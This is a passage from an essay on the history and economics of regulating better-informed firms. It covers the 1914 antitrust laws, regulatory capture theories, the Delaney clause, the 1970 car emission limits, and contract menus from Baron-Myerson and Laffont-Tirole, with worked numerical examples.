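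This is a strong reply to Taft, and to Wilson's claim that Congress already knew enough. It doesn't answer the worry that officials will come to think like the companies they watch, because the continuous contact that informs officials also exposes them to the companies' influence. The railroad commission's right to inspect company books, which Congress had strengthened in 1906, suggested that officials could compel firms to give them facts without relying on friendly relations. But books record what a company has done, so a commission that advises on future plans still needs the company's account of what it intends. Brandeis, who had once thought such advice possible, told the new trade commission in 1915 that it would inevitably be "hoodwinked" by businesses seeking approval for their plans.

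### The attempt to write a list

Wilson won the election and presented his programme to Congress on 20 January 1914. He wanted Congress to decide which practices to prohibit and to describe the violations in law "explicitly and item by item", so that businessmen would know what they could not do. He also asked for a trade commission, but only as "a clearing house for the facts" and a source of advice.

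Local price-cutting, one of the practices most often blamed for the rise of Standard Oil, showed how hard it was to write such a list. According to the New York Times report *Wilson Defines Position On Trusts* (1912), Wilson told a Cleveland audience that a company should not be free to keep a new competitor out by charging less in one town than in others.

In a hypothetical case, a refinery sells oil for 12 cents a gallon in most towns and 8 cents in the one town where a competitor has opened. The refinery may be trying to drive the competitor out, but the lower price could also have an ordinary explanation. The town may be close to the refinery, which makes delivery cheaper. The oil may be of a lower grade, or the buyers may be taking it in bulk. The competitor may also have cut its price first. A law that forbade every price difference would make these ordinary business practices crimes.

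Representative Henry Clayton of Alabama, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, drafted the first bills. His price clause of January 1914 allowed price differences for transport, quality and quantity, but not for matching a competitor's price. It applied where the seller intended to "injure or destroy a competitor". Since almost any successful competitor injures another, the committee narrowed this in May to "wrongful" injury. Edwin Webb, who took over as chairman, then said the bill needed no exception for matching a price, because a seller who did so had no wrongful intent. The word "wrongful" had turned the rule back into a standard, which still carried criminal penalties.

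Another bill forbade any arrangement to prevent "free and unrestricted competition", but was so broad that the administration soon disowned it. Small businesses, which the legislation was supposed to protect, began to fear that prosecutors would use it against them. Members of the Chamber of Commerce voted 531 to 22 against a law on price discrimination.

On 12 March Wilson told reporters that some definitions might create uncertainty where the law had become clear. In July he gave the example of a manufacturer that requires its local dealers to sell only its goods. This might make little difference in a city, where a competitor could find other dealers, but it could shut the competitor out of a country district with only a few possible dealers. A legislator could therefore describe the practice precisely and still not know whether it was harmful.

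### Rublee's clause and Wilson's change of mind

The House passed Clayton's bill on 5 June by 277 votes to 54, along with a bill for a commission that could investigate and publish its findings but not give orders. Representative Harry Covington, who managed the commission bill, promised "pitiless publicity". Victor Murdock, a Progressive from Kansas, objected that the commission would be too weak, saying it would go hunting in the trust jungles with a camera.

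By then Wilson had begun to move towards a stronger commission. Joseph Davies, his Commissioner of Corporations and head of the Bureau, had proposed one in December 1913. Under Davies's plan, the commission would investigate suspected violations of the Sherman Act, hold hearings and tell a company what to change. If the company did not comply within a set period of at least sixty days, the commission would report it to the Justice Department. Davies also suggested some specific prohibitions and, tentatively, Brandeis's presumption at 40 per cent of a market.

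The clause that Congress eventually adopted came from George Rublee, a lawyer who had worked on the creation of U.S. Steel and later advised Roosevelt. Brandeis, busy with a railroad case, asked him to help with the antitrust bills. Rublee drafted a general ban on unfair competition, which a commission would enforce by ordering firms to stop. Davies had little enthusiasm for it despite his own earlier plan, and the Attorney General, James McReynolds, discouraged it. Rublee took it to Wilson instead, meeting him on 21 May with Brandeis, Murdock and Representative Raymond Stevens, and again on 10 June, and Wilson agreed to back it. Much of the behind-the-scenes account comes from recollections Rublee gave when he was over eighty, and Winerman finds them imprecise in places.

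Rublee set out his reasons in a memorandum to Wilson on 10 July. He argued that any list of unfair practices would be long and soon incomplete, and that whether a practice was unfair depended on facts about the particular industry, which changed. He defined fair competition as competition "which is successful through superior efficiency". A firm competed unfairly if it used methods that shut out competitors who were efficient enough to survive. Rublee also stressed that the commission's orders would have no force until a court enforced them, and that the commission could not protect anyone from prosecution under the Sherman Act.

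Wilson had political reasons to agree. Elections were due in November, the economy was in recession, and Roosevelt was back and attacking his policies. A stronger commission might attract Progressive voters, and many businessmen wanted one too. But Wilson had expressed doubts about definitions two months before he met Rublee, so the drafting problems probably mattered as well. He gave up the claim that lawyers could define the trusts' methods in advance, but kept most of his position on the commission's power. It could not set prices or grant immunity, and he fought for broad court review of its decisions.

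The Senate debated whether the clause was clear enough. Senator Francis Newlands of Nevada, who led the debate for the bill, was confident that "five men of capacity and learning and experience" could determine what was unfair. Senator James Reed of Missouri tried to define the term with a list of acts, such as threats, frauds and false statements, and a general phrase to cover the rest. The Senate rejected his definition by 32 votes to 30. Senator William Borah of Idaho argued against Wilson's bill with an argument Wilson had made in 1912, predicting that the commission would give in to "propaganda" about the danger of disturbing business.

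### The two Acts of 1914

Congress passed both kinds of law in the autumn. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbade "unfair methods of competition", created a commission of five members to apply the ban, and let it demand annual and special reports from companies. The commission absorbed the Bureau of Corporations. The conference committee, which settled the differences between the House and Senate versions, explained in its report why Congress had not listed the unfair methods: "There is no limit to human inventiveness in this field." If Congress defined and forbade every known unfair practice, the committee wrote, it would immediately have to begin again. Rublee later said he had written the report himself.

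The Clayton Act nevertheless listed specific practices: price discrimination, contracts that stopped a buyer from dealing with the seller's competitors, purchases of other companies' stock, and people sitting on the boards of competing companies. The ban on shared directors was the closest to a fixed rule. It applied where one of the companies had more than $1 million in capital, so an official could detect most breaches from two lists of directors and a balance sheet, though someone still had to decide whether the companies competed. The first three practices were illegal only where the effect might be "to substantially lessen competition", which required a judgement about the market. Congress had also dropped the criminal penalties for these practices and given the commission a role in enforcing the bans.

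Reed had proposed a much simpler rule to exclude companies with more than $100 million in capital from interstate commerce. It would have been easy to apply, but like a compute threshold, it would have selected by size, regardless of what the companies were doing. The Senate rejected it by 36 votes to 16.

The clause on mergers shows how easily companies can evade a list. It forbade a company to buy a competitor's stock if this might lessen competition, but did not mention buying the competitor's factories and other assets. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1934, the companies completed their merger by transferring assets while the commission was still challenging the stock purchase. The Court held that the commission could no longer order them to separate. Congress did not close the gap until 1950.

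This supports the conference committee's distrust of lists, though not quite for the reason the committee gave. Congress left out asset purchases, a method that was already known, and took 36 years to add them. New Jersey's antitrust laws of 1913, which Wilson had signed as governor and sent to Clayton as a model, had dealt with the bonds that companies issued to pay for such purchases.

The general ban did not fill the gap either. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that the commission could not use its power over unfair methods to undo a purchase of assets. A standard may therefore cover new conduct that the enforcer has little power to remedy. Because "unfair" was left undefined, it would also have been hard to justify punishing a firm for breaking a ban it could not have understood beforehand, and the Act only let the commission order a firm to stop. Reed compared this to finding a man guilty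 of burglary and then telling him not to do it again. Until 1938, if a company disobeyed an order, the commission could only ask a court for an injunction.

Rublee's definition also required the commission to know a great deal. To decide whether a price cut was unfair, it had to find out whether the seller was more efficient or was taking a loss to ruin a competitor. The answer depended on the seller's costs, which the seller knew and the commission did not. The commission could demand reports, but its staff still had to interpret the figures industry by industry. Congress could write the law without understanding every industry because it left that work to the commission.

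Wilson did not choose commissioners mainly for this work. Winerman concludes that his first appointments reflected a distrust of both lawyers and economists, and that he now spoke of the commission chiefly as a help to business. The courts could also overrule the commission on what "unfair" meant. McReynolds, who had opposed Rublee's clause as Attorney General, was by then on the Supreme Court, and he rejected the commission's position in whole or in large part in each of its first eight appearances there, from 1920 to 1926.

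## Expert agencies, capture and numerical limits in statutes, 1930s to 1970s

Despite the Supreme Court's distrust of the Federal Trade Commission, Congress created new commissions for securities, broadcasting, labour relations and aviation during the New Deal of the 1930s. James Landis wrote the best-known defence of them, *The Administrative Process* (1938), which began as a series of lectures at Yale. Landis had clerked for Brandeis, helped to design the Securities and Exchange Commission, and sat on both that commission and the Federal Trade Commission.

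Landis made much the same case for continuous oversight as Theodore Roosevelt had in 1908, but turned it into a plan for organising the government. He thought officials became experts by working on one industry's problems fifty-two weeks a year, year after year. He wanted "more rather than less agencies", each specialised, protected from politicians, and able to write rules, prosecute and decide cases (Cuéllar, 2015, *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government*).

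Like the early railroad commissioners, these officials would learn the industry on the job. To do so, they needed time to study it as well as decide cases, and they had to spend years among its managers and lawyers without adopting their outlook. Cuéllar notes that Landis said little in 1938 about risks such as tunnel vision.

### Landis's second look

In December 1960 Landis sent President-elect John F. Kennedy a report criticizing the agencies. By then he had chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, and had lost the post after the airlines opposed his reappointment. He had also represented a client before the board. Ritchie's *Reforming the Regulatory Process* traces Landis's change of mind to these experiences.

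*Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* (Landis, 1960) found that commissioners had almost no time to study anything. One had to make a decision every five minutes of his working day, and another testified that he had made 18,000 decisions in five years. Assistants wrote the opinions, and many people believed that the commissioners rarely read the evidence. The agencies were also short of money. Registration statements for new securities filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission rose from 496 in the fiscal year 1950 to 1,628 in 1960, while Congress cut the Commission's authorised staff from 1,060 to 954.

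Landis thought the Federal Power Commission was the worst case. In 1954 the Supreme Court had ruled that the commission must regulate the rates of natural gas producers, and by July 1960 it had 2,313 producer rate cases pending. The commission said its existing staff would need 13 years to clear them, and it expected 6,500 more cases in that time. Even with three times the staff, it would not catch up until 2043.

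Much of this work was unnecessary. Landis cited a senator's calculation that exempting small producers would remove 4,191 companies from regulation, which supplied only about 9 per cent of the gas that interstate pipelines bought. The commission had also asked Congress in 1942 for power to let companies expand within an approved area without a new application each time. Congress granted that power, but the commission had still not used it 18 years later.

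In September 1960 the commission finally tried something closer to a fixed rule by setting a single price for each producing area instead of calculating one for each company. This reduced the work, but somebody still had to know what price was fair. Landis complained that the new area prices were close to the highest prices at the time, which had more than doubled in five years.

Technical knowledge did not always make an agency effective. Landis credited the staff of the Federal Communications Commission with considerable technical excellence, but thought the commission had "drifted, vacillated and stalled" in almost every major area. He blamed this mainly on the quality of the commissioners.

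Landis also saw a problem with his own theory of expertise, similar to one Woodrow Wilson had warned of in 1912. Officials needed informal contact with the industry to learn about it, but daily contact gradually led even honest officials to adopt the industry's view of the public interest. They seldom heard from the public except through complaints. Landis suggested a public counsel, an official who argues the public's side in an agency's cases, and remarked that such a lawyer was effective roughly in proportion to his ability to irritate the commissioners.

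Landis still supported commissions. He wanted better appointments, terms of about ten years and stronger chairmen, and wrote that "good men can make poor laws workable". Kennedy likewise told Congress that the quality of appointees mattered more than any reorganisation.

### From ageing commissions to captured ones

Five years before Landis's report, the political scientist Marver Bernstein gave a more pessimistic explanation in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which described the life cycle of a commission. A commission is created after a long public campaign. In its youth it is eager but inexperienced, and the industry's lawyers outmatch it. Once the law is in place, the public and politicians lose interest, and the commission learns to avoid conflict and rely on precedent. In old age it mainly protects the companies it regulates. On this account, the commission gains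 experience but loses the political support it would need to use that experience against the industry.

Bernstein was more cautious about the evidence than many who later cited him. He wrote in his 1961 article *The Regulatory Process* that the claim that industries captured their regulators had gained credence "partly by repetition", and that scholars had published few in-depth studies of it. Nor had anyone tested the assumption that commissions were expert. Weingast (1978) questioned whether an agency's age caused its capture. In his model, producers dominate an agency when voters stop rewarding politicians for acting on the issue, and the agency can recover when voters start to care again.

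By then, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland had tried to measure what commissions achieved. In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962) they compared electricity prices across American states in the early 1920s, when about a third still had no commission regulating electricity. Prices also depend on incomes, how many people live in cities, fuel costs and access to cheap hydroelectric power, so they used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Prices in regulated states were less than 5 per cent lower than in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most economists had assumed that regulation kept electricity much cheaper.

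The estimate was wrong because Stigler and Friedland had entered a regulated state in their data as 10 instead of 1, and had used common logarithms where the calculation called for natural ones. Sam Peltzman, a student and later a colleague of Stigler's, reran the regressions on the original data and reported the result in *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (Chicago Booth Review, 1993). If regulation lowered prices by 25 per cent, for example, the common logarithm of the price ratio, 0.75, would be about −0.125, and the coding error would shrink this to −0.0125. Reading −0.0125 as a natural logarithm would then give a price reduction of only about 1.2 per cent.

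With both errors corrected, prices in regulated states were about a quarter lower and output was more than 50 percent higher. The price difference was still not statistically significant, so the data were consistent with both a large effect and none. Even a precise estimate could have been misleading, because the states that created commissions might have differed from the others beforehand. In 1978 the economist Gregg Jarrell found that the states that regulated early had lower prices than the rest before regulation, and that their prices rose afterwards. Some of the corrected difference may therefore have existed before the commissions did.

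Later work tends to support Stigler's suspicions, though it addresses different questions. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, tracked prices over time and concluded that regulators were more likely to respond to the companies' concerns, intervening when prices and profits fell. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* reviews the research on investment. State commissions could protect a company from officials who cut its rates once it had built its plant, but the commissions' vulnerability to capture apparently outweighed this benefit.

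In a 1971 article, Stigler offered a theory of why regulation so often seemed to help producers. He wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". Coglianese points out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now the article most associated with it. In Stigler's account, politicians use their power to control prices and keep out competitors in exchange for votes, campaign money and jobs after office. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a rule costs each of ten million customers $2 a year and gives each of ten companies $2 million. No customer has much reason to find out about the rule or organise against it, while each company has good reason to follow it closely and lobby for it.

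In Stigler's theory, officials can know everything about an industry and still serve its interests. His argument also applies to legislators, since he drew no distinction between them and the regulators they appoint. In one of his tests, he compared states' truck weight limits with how much their farmers had invested in trucks. A weight limit is a fixed number that leaves officials little discretion, but an interest group can still influence the legislature that sets it. A precise statute therefore moves the opportunity for capture from the agency to the legislature, where more people may be watching.

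Peltzman in 1976 and Gary Becker in 1983 revised Stigler's theory so that regulators serve several groups at once, and Stigler came to accept the change. Moot (2004) notes that the deregulation of airlines, trucking and other industries from the late 1970s still surprised many social scientists. A theory in which the industry usually wins does not easily explain why established companies lost their protection.

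The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that a statute telling an agency only to serve the public interest gives it no standard to hold to when organised groups press their demands, so it bargains with them. He wanted courts to strike down such vague laws, as the Supreme Court had done with a major New Deal statute in 1935. He also wanted agencies to announce general rules early instead of working case by case, and regulatory statutes to expire after five to ten years unless Congress renewed them.

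Of these critics, Landis gave the most weight to missing knowledge, which he attributed to overwork and poor appointments. The others thought that even well-informed officials would fail, because of fading public support, bargaining or the rewards available to them. A railroad case supports their view. In *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures* (2019), Christine Wilson, a federal trade commissioner arguing against new rules for technology companies, recalls that the Southern Railway developed a more efficient grain car and asked to cut its rates by 60 per cent. The Interstate Commerce Commission allowed a cut of only 53.5 per cent, because the lower rate would have hurt barge operators. Customers paid the higher rate for four years. The railroad wanted to charge less and so had good reason to reveal its costs, which makes lack of information an unlikely explanation for the commission's decision.

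Lowi's remedy, however, requires Congress to know what to put in the statute. Congress failed to write a satisfactory list of unfair practices in 1914. It passed much more definite laws on food additives in 1958 and car exhaust in 1970, although nobody had the knowledge that an ideal rule on either subject would need.

### The Delaney clause

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 required companies to show that a new additive was safe before they sold it. Representative James Delaney of New York secured a provision that forbade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to treat any additive as safe if it was found to induce cancer in people or animals. The ban applied regardless of the amount in the food or the additive's benefits. In 1960 Congress passed a similar clause for colourings.

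The clause was a response to shared ignorance. Scientists could not say what dose of a carcinogen, if any, was harmless, so Congress did not ask officials to decide. Officials still had to judge whether an animal experiment was suitable and whether it showed that a substance caused cancer, but once they concluded that it did, they had no further discretion. The law also exempted substances that experts generally recognised as safe and those that the government had already approved, such as the nitrites in cured meat.

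In the late 1950s chemists usually measured traces in food in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion, and sometimes less. A ban with no minimum amount covers any amount that instruments can detect, so a thousandfold improvement in the instruments can make the ban a thousand times stricter without a change in wording. This mattered most for substances nobody added on purpose, such as chemicals from packaging, impurities in dyes and pesticide residues. Laboratories were also testing many more chemicals on animals, often at high doses, which added to the list of known carcinogens.

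Congress made its first exception in 1962, for drugs given to livestock. Farmers were fattening cattle with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that caused cancer in animals. The new law allowed such a drug if a government-approved test found no residue in the meat. Officials therefore set the real limit when they chose the test. By 1973, experiments with radioactively labelled DES had found traces in cattle livers that the approved test missed. The FDA tried to withdraw its approval of DES, lost in court in 1974 because it had not held a hearing, and banned the drug in 1979.

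Saccharin was politically harder to ban, because it was the only artificial sweetener then on sale. In 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder cancer in rats fed large amounts of it, the FDA proposed a ban. Dieters and diabetics protested. Congress blocked the ban for 18 months, ordered a warning label and further research, and then kept renewing the delay. Scientists later concluded that the way saccharin caused tumours in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

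The courts allowed some flexibility, but only in deciding what the clause covered. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), a case about plastic drink bottles, the FDA had inferred from the physics of diffusion that small amounts of the plastic's ingredients must pass into the drink, even where no test could detect them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency could disregard an amount too small to matter and decide that the substance was not a food additive. But in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the same court refused to let the FDA approve two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, although the agency estimated the lifetime risk from one of them at no more than one in 19 billion. The judges thought the clause's wording did not allow an exception for such small risks.

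In 1992 another appeals court applied the same strict reading to pesticide residues in processed food. Congress took pesticides out of the clause in 1996 and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to hold them to a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval for the colouring Red No. 3 in food because it caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said that the mechanism did not occur in humans.

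The clause saved officials from defending a safe dose against companies that knew their products better. But it tied the limit to laboratory methods, which kept changing, and gave officials no lawful way to use what scientists learned about dose. When the results became unacceptable, someone still had to make the judgement. That was usually Congress, which acted hurriedly in the case of saccharin.

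### The car emission limits of 1970

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year than 1970 models did. By 1976 they had to emit 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. Government scientists had derived these figures from estimates of how clean city air needed to be. Nobody had shown that a carmaker could mass-produce such cars. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, the bill's chief sponsor, told the Senate that Congress should decide what public health required and not limit itself to what seemed feasible. The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to none.

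Each car that broke the limits could bring a fine of up to $10,000, more than most new cars cost. The new EPA turned the percentages into grams per mile on a standard driving test and required cars to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The Act also let the agency's administrator delay a deadline by one year if a company showed, among other things, that it had tried in good faith to meet it and that the technology was not available. Congress had set aside the question of feasibility when it wrote the law, but the agency would have to consider it when a company asked for more time.

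The companies said the deadlines were impossible. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned in 1970 that the bill could stop car production after 1 January 1975. Congress could not check this, but it had some reason to doubt it. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the major carmakers of agreeing among themselves to hold back pollution controls, and they had settled the case without admitting the charge.

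Such claims had also proved wrong in California. State law required exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two workable devices, and the carmakers had said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers. The carmakers were then able to equip their 1966 models with their own controls.

In 1972 the carmakers applied for the one-year delay. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, refused, and they sued. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the appeals court in Washington found that no car had yet run 50,000 miles within the 1975 limits. The EPA had predicted success by adjusting the companies' test results, for example to allow for lower-lead petrol. The court held that the companies had to prove the technology was unavailable, but that once they had produced their data, the EPA had to show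 that its own predictions were reliable. The EPA had not done so, and the court sent the case back.

The judges also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. Delaying the limits needlessly would mean somewhat dirtier air for a year, while wrongly refusing a delay might shut down factories in an industry that supported a large part of the workforce. They doubted that the government would let this happen. If one big company could not meet the limits, they expected the government to relax them, which would penalise whichever rival had spent the most on meeting them. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors at the time. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but wrote that he did not know enough about the engineering calculations to judge them, and would rather have examined whether the agency's procedures were fair.

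Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973 and set looser interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California. More delays followed, first from the EPA and then from Congress, which was worried about fuel supplies after the oil embargo. In 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule.

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 Act, in grams per mile | Original model year | Model year in which the full limit applied |
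|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water, even though the full limits had not yet taken effect. General Motors fitted it across nearly its whole range, partly because engineers could then tune the engine for better fuel economy and let the converter clean the exhaust. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the converter depended on a separate EPA rule that required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. Congress had given the agency discretion over fuel, and the numerical limits would have achieved much less without that discretion.

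The rule worked as well as it did partly because an outsider could measure the result. An inspector could put a car on rollers, collect the exhaust and compare it with the limit without knowing how the engine worked. Better instruments made the reading more precise without lowering the limit, whereas under the Delaney clause they did lower it. The test still covered only a sample of how people drive, and some manufacturers later designed cars to cheat on it.

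Competitors also gave officials information that the big carmakers had no reason to volunteer. Catalyst manufacturers had an interest in showing that their product worked. In late 1972 EPA tests showed that a small Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter. American companies objected that this proved little about large cars, so Honda modified a Chevrolet Impala, which also met the limits. In February 1973 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged Honda's approach more promising than catalysts, which it expected to be costly and to wear out. By then the big companies had invested heavily in converters, and critics have argued that the tight deadline pushed them towards a device they could add to existing engines.

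The threat of a $10,000 fine on every car was less credible than it looked because, as the court said, officials could hardly close General Motors. A one-year delay with interim limits was a smaller threat, but officials could carry it out, and a company that did nothing risked being unable to sell cars in California while its rivals could. The pressure was weakest on nitrogen oxides, where no rival had a proven device in 1973. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit in August 1977, although Volvo had introduced a converter that also removed nitrogen oxides on its 1977 models in California.

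## The economics of regulating a better-informed firm, 1974 to 1993

In 1972 the EPA had to judge the carmakers' claims largely from the carmakers' own test data. Economists soon began to model such problems mathematically. They asked which rule would be best for a regulator that knows it is less informed than the firm, and how far even that rule would fall short of what a fully informed regulator could achieve.

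### A menu for a firm with hidden costs

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) considered a firm without competitors whose costs the regulator cannot see. The regulator can set the firm's price and can subsidise or tax the firm. Before the firm reports its cost, the regulator announces the price and the subsidy or tax that will follow each possible report. They looked for the schedule that gives the best average result without ever making a lie profitable or forcing the firm to run at a loss. The regulator loses nothing by ruling out lies, because if it can predict a lie, it can build the result into the schedule.

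In a simple example, one company supplies a town. The price customers will pay per unit is $20 minus the number of units on sale, so 12 units sell for $8 each. Each unit costs the company either $4 or $8 to make, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator cares only about the customers' net benefit, which is what the goods are worth to them minus everything they pay, including any tax that funds a subsidy.

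A regulator that knew the firm's cost would set the price equal to it. At $4, customers would buy 16 units and gain $128, an average of $8 a unit. At $8, they would buy 12 units and gain $72. With full knowledge, customers therefore gain $100 on average.

Suppose the regulator asks the company for its cost and sets the price at that figure. A company with a cost of $4 will say $8, sell 12 units at a profit of $4 each and keep $48, whereas reporting $4 would earn it nothing. The result is the same as fixing the price at $8 by statute, and customers get $72 whatever the true cost. A lower fixed price is worse, because a company with a cost of $8 would stop supplying. At a price of $4, customers would gain $128 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $64.

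The regulator can do better by letting the company choose between two contracts, which economists call a menu. Under one, the company makes 8 units and receives $8 for each, or $64. Under the other, it makes 16 units and receives $96.

A high-cost company breaks even on the 8-unit contract. If it posed as a low-cost company and took the 16-unit contract, it would spend $128 and receive only $96. A low-cost company spends $64 on 16 units and keeps $32. If it posed as a high-cost company, it would spend $32 on 8 units, receive $64 and keep the same $32, so one extra cent on the 16-unit contract would make it prefer that contract. The $32 is an information rent, the profit a firm keeps because the regulator cannot observe its true costs.

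| Policy | Customers' benefit if the cost is $4 | Customers' benefit if the cost is $8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | $128 | $72 | $100 |
| One fixed price of $8 | $72 | $72 | $72 |
| Menu of 16 or 12 units | $80 | $72 | $76 |
| Best menu, of 16 or 8 units | $96 | $64 | $80 |

In the best menu, the smaller contract is deliberately inefficient. The regulator does not buy a ninth unit from a high-cost company, even though customers value it at about $11 and the company could make it for $8. Every unit in the smaller contract adds $4 to what a low-cost company could earn by taking that contract, so the regulator has to add $4 to the payment for the larger contract as well. Cutting the smaller contract from 12 units to 8 costs customers $8 when the company's cost is high, but saves them $16 when it is low.

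Baron and Myerson express the same policy in prices and subsidies. A company that reports a cost of $8 charges customers $12 a unit and pays a tax of $32. A company that reports $4 charges $4 a unit and receives a subsidy of $32.

The menu is still a rule, since the regulator sets both contracts before the company acts, and an official who knew nothing about the industry could administer it. Customers lose an average of $28 under the fixed price, and the menu recovers $8 of that. The remaining $20 is the most they should pay for an audit that would reveal the company's cost.

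Baron and Myerson point out another solution, which wastes nothing. The regulator could let the company choose the price and give it the whole benefit from its sales. The company would then choose the same price as a fully informed regulator, because that price makes the total benefit as large as possible. But customers would end up with nothing. The regulator could charge the company $72 in advance, which a company of either type would accept, but customers would still be no better off than under the fixed price of $8. A regulator that valued the company's profit as highly as the customers' benefit would not mind this, so not knowing the cost causes a loss only when the regulator wants to keep the profit down.

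Many regulators can neither subsidise nor tax the firms they oversee. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, found conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy for such regulators. In the example, a low-cost company would like to charge $12, so it would never choose a low price if the regulator let it pick from several. Because the regulator cannot offer payments, its best option is to cap the price at $8, and the gain from $72 to $80 is lost.

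The result also depends on what the firm knows. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) assumes that the firm knows more than the regulator about demand, rather than about its costs. If each further unit costs more to make than the one before, the right price is higher when demand is strong. A firm facing strong demand also gains most from a high price, so the regulator can get it to use its knowledge entirely in the public interest. If each further unit costs less, the right price falls as demand grows, but a firm facing strong demand still gains most from a high price. The regulator then cannot benefit from the firm's knowledge and sets a single price.

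### Effort that the accounts do not show

Baron and Myerson assumed that the regulator never sees the firm's costs. In practice regulators can often inspect the accounts, as the Interstate Commerce Commission could after 1906. But accounts don't show whether a high cost comes from a difficult job or from lazy management. Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986) models this problem. The regulator in the model observes the final cost, but not how efficient the firm was to begin with or how hard its managers worked to cut costs.

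Suppose a government wants a bridge. (The figures are invented, in millions of dollars.) Without special effort, the bridge would cost one kind of contractor 160 and another kind 140. Both kinds are equally common, and only the contractor knows which kind it is. The contractor's managers can cut the cost, but the effort is a burden to them, equivalent to 5 for a saving of 20 and to 20 for a saving of 40. Beyond 40, the added burden is greater than the added saving.

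If the government reimburses whatever the contractor spends, managers have no reason to save anything, and the government pays 150 on average. It could instead offer a fixed price. A high-cost contractor would accept no less than 140, because after saving 40 it would still spend 120, and its managers' effort counts as another 20. At that price, both kinds of contractor save as much as they should, but a low-cost contractor spends only 100 and keeps 20 after allowing for its managers' effort.

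The best menu costs the government 135 on average, compared with 130 under full knowledge. One contract pays a flat 125. The other reimburses the contractor's costs up to 140 and adds a fee of 5. A low-cost contractor takes the flat payment, cuts its cost to 100 and keeps 5 after its managers' burden of 20. It could also keep 5 under the reimbursement contract by making no effort, so it has no reason to prefer reimbursement. A high-cost contractor would lose 15 on the flat payment, so it accepts reimbursement. It saves 20 to stay within the limit, and the fee just covers its managers' burden.

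Economists call a contract high-powered if the firm keeps most of what it saves, and low-powered if the government reimburses most of what the firm spends. A high-powered contract makes managers work but leaves more profit with a firm that was efficient anyway. The regulator has to balance managers' effort against the firm's profit, and the menu of contracts lets it use a different balance for each kind of firm.

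Laffont and Tirole valued profit as highly as consumers' benefit, but assumed that raising public money is costly because taxes distort the economy. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) concludes that this approach and Baron and Myerson's lead to similar results. It cites Laffont's suggestion that raising a dollar in tax costs society about $1.30 in developed countries and well over $2 in poorer ones.

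Both menus work only if the regulator keeps to their terms after the firm has revealed its costs. Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) describes the regulator's temptation to "ratchet", or turn this year's savings into next year's requirement. A firm that expects this may hold back from cutting or revealing its costs.

Suppose the regulator of the town's supplier offers the best menu for a year and then writes a new contract using what it has learned. A company that took the 16-unit contract has shown that its cost is $4 a unit, so it will earn nothing in the second year. A low-cost company that posed as a high-cost one would earn $32 in the first year and another $48 in the second, when the regulator would pay it $8 each for 12 units. To persuade a low-cost company to reveal its cost, the regulator would have to pay $144 for 16 units in the first year, which would give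 the company $80 of profit. But a high-cost company could make those units for $128, so it would also take the $144 and leave after a year, and the menu would no longer separate the two types.

This is a problem for any rule that officials intend to revise. They need firms' results to revise it well, but a firm that expects its best results to lead to a stricter rule has a reason to withhold them.

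### What an official's silence is worth

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) made hidden information central to the theory of capture, whereas Stigler's version had not depended on it. In their model, an agency stands between Congress and the firm and sometimes finds out the firm's true costs. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can conceal what it has found.

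If an agency could prove to Congress that the town's supplier had a cost of $4, the company would lose its rent of $32. The company would pay as much as $32 to keep the agency silent, perhaps by giving officials well-paid jobs later. A company with a cost of $8 earns no rent no matter what the agency reports, so it has no reason to pay.

Congress could reward officials for bringing it evidence. Suppose a dollar the company spends on favours is worth only 50 cents to an official, because the favours have to be indirect. A bonus of $16 for proof of a low cost would then be enough to outbid the company. Congress could also reduce the rent the company is trying to protect. If the smaller contract were for 6 units instead of 8, the rent would fall to $24 and the necessary bonus to $12, but customers would lose some useful output when the cost was high.

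Laffont and Tirole found that the general response to the danger of capture is to reduce the stakes interest groups have in regulation. When the threat is capture by producers, this leads to low-powered contracts, under which the government reimburses most of a firm's costs. If the government reimburses all of a contractor's costs, the contractor makes no profit from its private information about them, so it has little to gain from an official who conceals that information.

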